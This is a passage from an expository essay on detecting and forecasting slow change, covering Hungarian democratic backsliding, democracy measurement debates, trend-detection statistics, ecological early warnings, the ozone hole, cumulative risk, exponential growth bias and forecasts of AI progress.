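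That turned out to be too pessimistic. Péter Magyar, who had spent twenty years in Fidesz, campaigned for two years, mostly in small towns and villages, sometimes visiting six or eight a day. In April 2026 his party, Tisza, won 54% of the vote and 70% of the seats, helped by the same winner's bonus that had favored Orbán. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that this is nearly a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

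Without the bonus, if seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107 of the 199 seats. That would have been enough to govern, but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution and remove the officials Fidesz had entrenched. The bonus therefore gave Magyar the power to dismantle Orbán's system, which Orbán had been able to build because of the same distortion.

Bermeo argued that modern backsliding is easier to reverse than the older kinds, and Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, concludes from Orbán's defeat that governments like his can be more vulnerable than they appear. The election partly supports both claims, but defeating Orbán took sixteen years and an unusually capable opponent, and three earlier coalitions had failed. Reversal also requires more than winning an election. Scheppele, in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*,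 stresses that many officials who can block change remain in place and that most public institutions are very different from what they were before 2010.

The new government's two-thirds majority and high public trust have allowed it to reshape the state quickly, according to *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW). In June the government limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the post, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. Term limits are respectable, and many Hungarians wanted the old system gone, but a retroactive rule that excludes the government's main rival is the sort of measure people should judge against a fixed standard. Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports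 broad public support for undoing Orbán's system, along with analysts' warnings of a backlash. Sadurski is unsure whether using Fidesz's own methods against it will be good for Hungarian democracy.

Scheppele's priorities would be to reform the Constitutional Court, restore judicial checks and redesign the electoral system, according to ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*. Redesigning the electoral system would require Tisza to give up an advantage it now has.

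### Why voters might consent

Hungarian voters re-elected Orbán three times, and some of them probably noticed what he was doing. Two mathematical models explain how people might see a government eroding democracy and still keep it in power. The models show that this could happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it does.

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, model elected governments that subvert democracy piece by piece, making themselves harder to vote out. Their citizens understand what is happening and think ahead. One result is that citizens who like a government enough will knowingly let it erode democracy, because the way to stop the erosion is to remove the government. A simplified version of this choice uses four quantities:

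- v is what citizens gain by keeping this government rather than its rival for another term.
- q is the chance that they will later want to get rid of it.
- s is the chance that by then they won't be able to.
- w is what it would cost them to be stuck with it.

They keep the government as long as

v > q × s × w

If v is 2, q is 0.5 and w is 10, citizens will tolerate erosion until s reaches 0.4. A government that raises s by 0.05 at a time can take only about eight steps. Citizens keep track of the total, so the government gains nothing by going slowly.

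Citizens who weighed each step alone would instead accept all twenty, because each adds only 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.25 to the expected loss, which is less than 2. They would end up with a government they could not remove. This is creeping normality, and it happens only if citizens do not add up the steps. If they do, the erosion is an informed choice. That choice may still be regrettable, because v also rises when the rival looks worse, so a government can win consent by making people afraid of the opposition.

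Grillo and Prato (2023), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume instead that citizens judge a leader partly by comparison with what they expected, and that the leader's own behavior changes those expectations. Let D be the quality of democracy that citizens end up with, R the quality they had come to expect, and k the weight they give to the difference. In simplified form,

approval = D + k × (D − R)

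A leader who leaves the courts alone delivers D = 10 when citizens expect 10, and gets an approval of 10. Another leader announces a plan to control the courts. Citizens think democracy is equally likely to end up at 9 or at 3, so they now expect 6. If the leader then settles for 9, approval is 9 + 3k. This exceeds 10 for any k above a third, so a leader who does less damage than citizens expected can be more popular than one who does none.

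The result is surprising because these citizens value democracy and dislike the damage. It assumes that people care about the gap between outcome and expectation, are unsure of the leader's intentions, and lower their expectations before they pass judgment. If they kept R at 10, approval would be 9 − k, so the leader would lose support and have no incentive to do the damage.

Here the baseline falls because people take the threat seriously, whereas in the fishery it fell because they forgot. Real cases are hard to classify. In 2017 Poland's government proposed three bills on the judiciary, and the president vetoed two after protests. A Pole who had feared all three might have felt relieved, but that relief doesn't show that anyone planned the retreat.

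### Has democracy declined worldwide?

Researchers can show that democracy eroded in one country by studying its history. To show a worldwide decline, they need a measure that stays consistent from year to year, and they disagree about whether they have one.

The best-known measures come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. It asks several experts on each country to rate things such as court independence and press freedom, and combines their answers with a statistical model. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* found that by 2024 democracy had fallen back to its 1985 level for the average person in the world, but only to its 1996 level when averaged across countries.

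The two dates differ because one average gives every person equal weight and the other gives every country equal weight. India has about 18% of the world's people but is only one of nearly 180 countries in the data, so a decline there moves the average per person roughly thirty times as much as the average per country. A headline that gives only one average can mislead, because the average per person describes how people live and the average per country describes how governments behave.

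In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) collected indicators that need little expert judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade, though they did not deny that particular countries had become less democratic. They suggested that experts might instead have become more pessimistic, but could not rule out a decline in things that only expert judgment can detect.

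In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means. They found little evidence that growing pessimism explained the experts' ratings.

Much of the dispute is about what it means when ruling parties keep losing elections. If governments were tilting elections in their own favor, Little and Meng's critics need to explain why they don't win more often. One answer is that unpopular governments may cheat more because they expect to lose, in which case they could lose about as often as before even though elections are less fair. Hungary shows how counting defeats can mislead. The ruling party's loss in 2026 looks like healthy democracy by that measure, although the party had spent sixteen years bending the rules. Its three victories from 2014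 to 2022 would be counted the same way whether they came from popularity or unfair advantage.

Bermeo's account gives another reason why the two kinds of measure may diverge. If leaders replace ballot stuffing with biased media rules and pressure on judges, simple counts of fraud will fall while the experts' ratings get worse, and both could be accurate.

Experts' standards could also drift, in either direction. For any rating,

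measured change = real change − change in the standard

Suppose experts scoring on a scale from 0 to 1 become stricter by 0.005 a year. Scores would fall by 0.05 over a decade even if nothing else changed. If the experts became more lenient at the same rate, a real decline of 0.05 over the decade would not show up in the scores.

Experts might become more lenient for the reason Pauly gave for fisheries scientists. Someone who began studying a country after its courts lost their independence may see weak courts as normal there. Experts might become stricter if they behave like the participants in Levari and Gilbert's experiments, who widened their idea of a threatening face as such faces became rare. With less open fraud to report, experts may mark countries down for offenses they once ignored. Constant news about democratic decline could also make them interpret ambiguous events more negatively.

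V-Dem already asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries, which helps it correct for differences between strict and lenient raters. If the same experts rated the same descriptions again every few years, any change in their ratings would have to come from the experts themselves.

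## How to detect a slow trend in noisy records

Even if experts' standards never drifted, their ratings of democracy would vary a little from year to year, as fish catches and temperatures do. One year's figure is therefore very weak evidence about a slow trend. In the fishery whose catch shrinks by 1% a year, with random swings of about 5%, an 8% drop in a single year would alarm the fishermen, but a drop that large is only about 1.16 times as likely there as in a stable fishery. Someone who had put the chance of a lasting decline at 50% should now raise it only to 54%.

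### How many years it takes

Detection time is the length of record that it takes to tell a trend of a given size from noise. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for it, meant for scientists planning monitoring stations:

n ≈ [ (3.3σ / |ω|) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

Here n is the number of years of monthly records, σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, and ω is the trend per year. The carry-over, φ, is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. If φ is 0.5 and one month is 4 units above the trend, the next month will be 2 units above it on average.

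The formula follows from the error in a fitted trend line, which is roughly

σ / n^(3/2) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))

This error shrinks quickly as n grows, because a longer record has more points and also spreads them over a longer time. By convention, researchers treat a trend as real if the estimate is more than two standard errors from zero. But the estimate varies by chance, so a true trend of exactly two standard errors would pass only half the time. To pass 90% of the time, the true trend must be about 1.3 standard errors larger, which is where the 3.3 comes from.

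With σ = 1, ω = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, the formula gives about 15 years. Without carry-over (φ = 0), it gives about 10, because each month then adds fresh information. Halving the trend multiplies the wait by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, so it rises from 15 years to more than 23 with carry-over, and from 10 to about 16 without it.

The fishery has only one figure a year, so the 3.3 becomes 11.4 (3.3 × √12), and σ and φ now describe yearly noise. With independent swings of 5%, a decline of 1% a year takes about 15 years to detect, by which time the catch has fallen 14%. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, detection takes about 21 years. After five years, the test would detect the decline about 9 times in 100, so finding "no significant trend" in a five-year record is almost no evidence that the catch is stable.

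Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a change of 5% per decade in ozone near the ground would take 12 years to detect at Cape Grim in Tasmania and 56 in Samoa. A trend can therefore be detected sooner in a place or measure with a small expected change and little noise than in one with a larger change but more noise. These estimates are rough because φ is hard to estimate from a short record. For an ozone series at Tateno in Japan, the formula gave about 14 years, but estimating φ from two years of data left a plausible range of 9 to 20.

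The formula also assumes that disturbances fade at a steady rate. If they never fade, φ is 1 and the predicted wait is infinite. Cohn and Lins (2005) point out that people seldom argue about the size of a trend in river flow or temperature, but its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the noise.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A fishery manager may not want to wait 15 years to find out whether a trend is real. A cumulative-sum chart, which engineers use to monitor factory processes, keeps a running total of how far a measure has fallen short of its target level. JMP's software guide *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for detecting small shifts, including gradual drift.

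Suppose a fishery normally lands 100 tons a year, with a standard deviation of 5 tons. Each year the manager takes the shortfall from 100, subtracts an allowance of 2.5 tons for ordinary bad luck, and adds the result to the total. If the total would go below zero, it resets to zero, so a few good years long ago can't offset a decline now:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + 100 − catch − 2.5)

The alarm goes off when S passes a limit, here 20. The catches below are invented.

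| Year | Catch | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 101 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 92 | +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 100 | −2.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 89 | +8.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 97 | +0.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 93 | +4.5 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 92 | +5.5 | 22.0 (alarm) |
| 10 | 98 | −0.5 | 21.5 |
| 11 | 87 | +10.5 | 32.0 |
| 12 | 91 | +6.5 | 38.5 |

No catch falls below 85 tons, the usual three-standard-deviation limit for testing a single value. The 92-ton catch that sets off the alarm is not unusual, since the manager had seen one the same size five years earlier. The alarm goes off because the catch was also 100 tons or less in six of the previous eight years.

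A lower limit would have given an earlier warning but more false alarms (warnings when no lasting change is under way). The table gives approximate averages for independent noise.

| Limit | Years between false alarms in a stable fishery | Years to detect a lasting drop of 5 tons | Alarm in the invented series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | Year 6 |
| 20 | 340 | 8 | Year 9 |
| 25 | 930 | 10 | Year 11 |

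With the middle limit, false alarms are rare for one fishery, but an agency that watches 100 stable fisheries would get one about every three and a half years. The method is still much better than testing each year separately. A single-year test with the same rate of false alarms would need a limit of about 86 tons and would take 25 years on average to detect the lasting drop of 5 tons.

The right limit depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed trend would do. The limit can be low if an alarm only prompts someone to count the young fish, because a false alarm then does little harm, but it should be higher if an alarm closes the fishery.

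The method also depends on keeping the 100 fixed. If the manager replaced it each year with the average of the previous three catches, a decline of 1 ton a year would produce an average shortfall of only 2 tons. That is less than the allowance, so the total would keep falling back to zero.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Weather services have this problem with their official baselines, the climate "normals." A normal is a 30-year average that weather services now update each decade, so 1991–2020 replaced 1981–2010. Suppose a place warms by a steady 0.02°C a year, with no noise, and its weather service adopts each new normal as soon as the 30 years are complete.

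| Year | Normal in use | Degrees above that normal | Degrees above 1961–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1971–2000 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2011 | 1981–2010 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 2020 | 1981–2010 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 2021 | 1991–2020 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 2030 | 1991–2020 | 0.49 | 1.09 |

The place is exactly as far above the current normal in 2030 as it was in 2010. Each update to the normal immediately lowers the reported excess by 0.2°C, so a forecaster may describe a month as average that they would have called warm a year earlier. Unlike personal memory of the weather, this baseline moves by a published rule, so anyone can undo the effect.

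A farmer choosing a crop or a utility planning for winter demand needs an updated baseline, because an average centered on 1975 would mislead them about what the weather is usually like now. The World Meteorological Organization therefore recommends the updated normals for such purposes but keeps 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term climate change. Agencies that publish comparisons with both baselines can show whether a month is unusual for the current climate without hiding how far the climate has moved.

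A fixed baseline can also mislead if it comes from an unusual period. Thirty years is long enough to average out most freak seasons, and choosing the period before looking at the results helps too.

### Finding when a change happened

A structural-break test estimates when a measure changed. For each possible date, it fits one average (or trend line) to the data before the date and another to the data after it, then measures how much better the two fit than a single one fitted to the whole record. The date with the largest improvement is the best guess.

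In the invented catches, the best-fitting break comes after year 5. The average is 98.4 tons before it and 92.4 after. But a break after year 3 fits almost as well, and so does a straight line falling by 0.87 tons a year. Twelve years of data aren't enough to tell whether the loss was sudden or gradual.

Trying many dates also makes it easy to find a break by luck. Dividing the improvement by the noise variance gives a score of 4.2 for the break after year 5. For a single date chosen in advance, a score of 3.8 would be significant at the usual 5% level. After a search through all the dates, the threshold is closer to 9, so this break fails. (The cumulative-sum chart had an advantage here, since the manager supplied the old average, while the test has to estimate it from a few years.)

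Break tests work better in hindsight because it takes time to collect enough data to estimate the new level. One year after a break, the estimate of the new average is based on only one year's catch. Its standard error is 5 tons, so a real drop of 6 tons is hard to tell from a bad season. After ten years, the standard error is 1.6 tons. Economists watching American factory jobs in 2003 faced the same difficulty.

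Ignoring a break can also create a false trend. Weatherhead and colleagues fitted a trend to ultraviolet readings from Albuquerque and found a clear decline of about 0.9% a year. Once they allowed for a sudden drop of about 9% in September 1986, there was no clear trend. They did not know what had caused the drop, but such jumps often come from a new instrument or a changed site. Allowing for a jump halfway through a record adds about 50% to the time needed to detect a trend. The easiest remedy is to run the old and new instruments side by side for a while to measure the jump.

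### Warnings before an abrupt shift

All these methods look for a change in the level of a measurement, so they may find nothing when a slow change weakens a system that then fails suddenly. A shallow lake can stay clear for years as fertilizer washes in, because its underwater plants hold down the sediment. Once too much has built up, the plants die and the lake turns murky. Reducing the fertilizer to its level just before the collapse doesn't bring the plants back, since they can't grow in murky water.

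In 2009 the Dutch ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that such systems may give a warning. The review, which is included in a coauthor's doctoral thesis, *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011), centers on the idea that a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Similarly, as a valley gradually becomes shallower, a ball in it still rests at the bottom but takes longer to roll back after a push.

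If x is the distance from the resting point, then a simple version is

x(t+1) = φ × x(t) + new disturbance

This φ is the same carry-over that lengthens detection times, but here a rise in φ is the signal. After three steps, a push of 10 units shrinks to about 1.3 when φ is 0.5, but only to 7.3 when φ is 0.9. At higher φ, disturbances accumulate, so the variance grows too. It is proportional to 1/(1 − φ²), which makes it about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Researchers therefore look for rising carry-over and variance, or push the system gently and time its recovery.

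In one of the few tests on a whole ecosystem, researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilize its food web and monitored a neighboring lake for comparison. According to *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. Dakos also found rising carry-over before eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past.

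The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings doubted that the warning signals were reliable enough to use. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), they took three records that end in a collapse or abrupt shift. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point. They then simulated 500 new records from each model and counted how often a warning signal appeared in each set. The table shows the share of approaching shifts they detected when they allowed false alarms in 5% of the stable runs.

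| Record | Using rising variance | Using the fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population (40 points) | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory (16 points) | 5% | 34% |
| Start of an ancient glaciation (121 points) | 5% | 100% |

Rising variance did no better than chance for the water fleas and the glaciation, even though the simulations matched the theory's assumptions. The fitted models did much better, especially with a long record. But even with a 25% detection rate, about four in five alarms would be false if 1 system in 20 were nearing a tipping point. Out of 1,000 systems, the test would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag about 48.

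Their other objection is that researchers who study only past collapses may find warnings that would have been useless at the time. For *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), they simulated populations in an environment that never deteriorated and picked out 266 that had died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and carry-over just before they died out. A population that dies out by chance usually does so in a quick run of losses, which looks like slow recovery. The whole-lake experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the lake before its food web changed.

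Another ecologist, John Drake, replied that the pattern might at least help forecast chance collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, answered by simulating a system with only one stable state, so it could not tip into another. The same pattern appeared whenever the system wandered by chance far from its resting point. A system can also tip without warning after a sudden outside shock, such as a jump in fishing, or when a slow pressure suddenly speeds up. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) adds that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

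*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested warning signals of collapse in temperature records from ten honeybee hives in northern Italy. Five had a severe infestation of parasitic mites and collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Each signal's score was how often it ranked a hive that collapsed as more at risk than one that survived, with 0.5 equal to chance. In the daily records, variance scored 0.32 and carry-over 0.48, both below chance, while a simple fall in average temperature scored 0.57. In readings taken every 20 minutes, average temperature scored 0.66.

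With five hives in each group, chance alone would typically move these scores by about 0.19 in either direction, so the test can't show that the average works or that the other signals never do. The researchers' simulations were more informative: one year of data produced no lasting significant signal, and even with frequent measurements the signals took about 1,600 days to emerge, far too long for a beekeeper. A break test didn't help either, because it found a change point in all ten hives, mostly around mid-October, when healthy colonies also cool down for winter.

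### Carbon dioxide: a trend that was easy to see

In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began to measure carbon dioxide continuously on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Earlier measurements from different places had varied so much that scientists could not agree whether the gas was increasing. Keeling chose sites far from traffic and forests, and repeatedly checked his instruments against reference gases.

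Even on Mauna Loa, the carbon dioxide concentration rises and falls by about 6 parts per million over a year, as northern plants grow and decay. The underlying rise in the early years was less than 1 part per million a year, so anyone who compared May with September would have seen a fall. But the seasonal cycle is regular enough to subtract, and little noise remains. With monthly noise of 0.4 parts per million, a trend of 0.8 parts per million a year and a carry-over of 0.8, the detection formula gives about three years to detect the trend. In 1960, Keeling reported a rise, using measurements from Antarctica as well.

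The average carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa rose from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to about 425 in 2024. The yearly increase has also grown, to more than 2 parts per million. Governments have had a fixed baseline and a trend with almost no noise for more than sixty years, so their slowness to cut emissions is mostly a failure to act on a change they could see.

### The ozone hole and the low satellite readings

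Scientists monitoring the ozone layer in the early 1980s expected a slow decline. Bhartia and McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the satellite data, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that models predicted total ozone would fall by only about 1% per decade. Given the noise in the Tateno ozone record, a trend that small would take about 27 years to detect.

The loss over Antarctica was much larger. British scientists had measured ozone there since the late 1950s, when spring values were around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone layer's thickness. Spring values fell steadily from the mid-1970s, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. They dropped below 200 units at the Halley research station in October 1983. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published evidence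 of the decline in May 1985.

NASA's software flagged satellite ozone readings below 180 units, because the calculation relied on standard ozone profiles that didn't go that low, but it kept the data. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team noticed the problem within hours of processing the October 1983 readings. In the popular version of the story, NASA's computers rejected the low readings as errors, and nobody there noticed until the British paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had told this version before correcting it on RealClimate in 2017.

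Processing ran about nine months late, so this was already the middle of 1984. The team first suspected a fault in the aging satellite, then checked its readings against the ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units, a normal value and roughly double the satellite's figure, but its operators had used the wrong channels on the instrument, and the station later retracted the readings. The satellite team confirmed the low values only with new data from October 1984. That December, five months before the British paper, they submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

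Farman remembered it differently, saying in an interview quoted in the comments on RealClimate that NASA's system was flagging much of the October data but nobody was looking at it. The conference summary is good evidence that the team had recognized the low values before Farman's paper came out, though it doesn't show how quickly they noticed them.

Scientists had earlier chances to detect the ozone hole. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls mapping rejected satellite readings in 1978 and finding that they clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley, but the letter went to a center that didn't handle the satellite data. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented unusually low readings from another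 Antarctic station in 1984, but few people noticed.

An automatic filter therefore caused only a small part of the delay. The people who had the low readings on file compared them with a faulty ground record, or did not know that others had seen the same thing.

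## How to forecast slow and compounding change

Statistical tests can show that a slow change has begun, but a forecaster has to predict how far it will go. The usual forecasting question, whether something will happen in the next year, is badly suited to estimating that.

Suppose a country has a 3% chance each year of losing its independent courts. A forecaster who answers "no" every January will be right 97% of the time, yet over 25 years the loss is more likely than not. Cumulative risk is the probability that an event happens at least once over a whole period. If the chance is f in each year and the period lasts T years,

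cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − f)^T

because (1 − f)^T is the chance of getting through every single year. At 3% a year, the risk over 25 years is 53%. At 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100% for the century, and averaging them would give 1%.

The same problem affects how researchers score forecasters. The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The table gives the expected scores for the courts example.

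| Question | Forecaster who always says 0% | Forecaster who knows the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen this year? | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Will it happen within 25 years? | 0.533 | 0.249 |

On one-year questions, it is almost impossible to distinguish a forecaster who knows the risk exactly from one who assumes that nothing ever changes.

Gradual change works the same way. In the fishery whose catch shrinks by 1% a year with random swings of 5%, a forecaster who ignores the trend will have a typical error of 5.1% when predicting next year's catch, compared with 5.0% for one who knows about it. When predicting the catch 25 years ahead, the forecaster who ignores the trend will have a typical error of about 23%, because the catch will have fallen by 22%.

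### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Long-range forecasts are hard to learn from because hardly anyone records them properly and then waits to see whether they come true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old forecasts were often too vague to check and seldom came with probabilities. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored because nobody specified how accurate "reliable" meant.

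*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. A slow-motion variable is a feature of the world that rarely changes in one year but may well change over decades. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 border changes and secessions. By 2022, all the answers could be scored.

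The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every country a probability equal to the average rate at which the event occurred. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that rate beforehand. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Topic and period | No change | Average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
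| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the nuclear experts did no better than a rule that always predicts no change. Over 25 years, their error was less than half the rule's. They beat the non-experts too, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, the experts had given an average chance of 72% and the non-experts 52%. The experts also had a lower rate of false alarms. When they gave a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts.

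Expertise did not help in forecasting border changes. The border experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while theories of secession are much less settled.

The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge its faults. Only four people in 1988 and eleven in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, based on how they described their work. They judged about one country a minute, on a scale with no options between 0 and 10%, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Only three countries changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, but those three countries account for every positive outcome, so there is much less evidence than 126 separate cases would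 provide. The experts had also given nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the non-experts had given it 13%, so the experts would have scored worse on that question if a war had broken out.

The study also tested whether forecasters understood cumulative risk. If the risk stays constant, an event with a 20% chance of happening within five years has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the figures that constant risk implies. The researchers suspect that people stayed anchored to their first number.

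A forecaster can put the 25-year risk well below 67% without making any mistake about probability. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is trying to build a bomb, and that if it is trying, it has a 40% chance of success every five years. The five-year risk is 20%, which compounds to 67% over 25 years if the risk stays constant. But the risk falls over time, because a country that has gone ten years without a bomb is more likely than it was at the start to be one that isn't trying. The 25-year risk is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46%.

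### Exponential growth bias

People make a similar mistake about compound growth. Something that grows by 7% a year for 30 years becomes 7.6 times as large, but adding up the percentages suggests that it will only roughly triple. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias.

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. In problems like this, two thirds of people often gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growth processes. In a later experiment, Wagenaar and Han Timmers found that showing people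 more points along the same curve did not improve their estimates either.

Other researchers have found the bias outside the laboratory. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for correct answers about compound interest. About a third answered as if interest did not compound, and the more biased people had saved less. Lammers, Crusius and Gast's *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) found that Americans in March 2020 thought the virus was spreading linearly. Warning people about the bias helped in these experiments, unlike the 1975 instructions, perhaps because the growth they were asked about was less extreme.

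The bias explains less about creeping normality than it might seem to. At 1% a year for 25 years, simple addition gives 25% growth and compounding gives 28%, a difference that would rarely matter. The error becomes large only when growth is fast or lasts a very long time. When something shrinks, ignoring compounding makes the loss look bigger, so people who miss a slow decline must be making some other mistake. If a catch falls 1% a year, a fisherman who subtracts 1% of the original catch each year would expect to lose half of it in fifty years, but the true loss is about 40%.

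### Solar power and interest rates

The forecasts of professional agencies are a harder test, because their staff can calculate compound growth. In the reference scenario of the International Energy Agency's 2009 *World Energy Outlook*, the world's solar capacity grew from about 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had about 1,400 gigawatts by 2023. Even Greenpeace's 2009 scenario of 921 gigawatts by 2030, which had seemed wildly optimistic, was too low.

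The IEA's figures imply average growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth to 2023 was about 34%. Its scenario implied average installations of only 10.5 gigawatts a year, less than the world installed in 2010. Later editions repeated the pattern, projecting roughly level yearly installations while actual installations kept rising.

The agency's numbers were low partly because its reference scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies. Governments did adopt new policies, solar panels became much cheaper as factories made more of them, and lower prices increased demand. The agency's mistake was largely to leave out this loop, although it looks like exponential growth bias. Readers who treated the scenario as a forecast were also mistaken, because the IEA has always insisted that its scenarios are not forecasts.

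Forecasters made a different error with interest rates by repeatedly expecting them to return to what had once been normal. The yearly average rate on ten-year US government bonds fell from 13.9% in 1981 to 1.8% in 2012. In a 2015 survey, *Long-Term Interest Rates*, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers acknowledged that forecasters had largely missed this decline. In February 2013, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for Congress, projected that the rate would average 5.2% in 2019–2023, but it averaged 2.3%. The table compares that projection with two simple rules that anyone could have applied at the time.

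| Method | Forecast for 2019–2023 | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | 5.2% | +2.9 |
| No change from 2012 | 1.8% | −0.5 |
| Straight line through 1981 and 2012 | −1.7% | −4.0 |

The forecasters used an old baseline and treated a lasting change as a temporary departure from it, a mistake that has nothing to do with compounding. This is almost the reverse of shifting baseline syndrome, in which people forget the old level. Of the three methods, the simplest did best and extending the trend did worst. This is only one episode, and rates did eventually rise, to about 4.2% in 2024. But it shows why a forecaster who believes in a slow trend should still compare the forecast with one that assumes no change.

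### Who underestimated AI

Progress in artificial intelligence has tested forecasts unusually quickly, since measures that people expected to move over a decade have moved in a year or two. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

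| Measure | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
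| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most. He traces his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equally large step from 10% leads to about 20%, not 12%.

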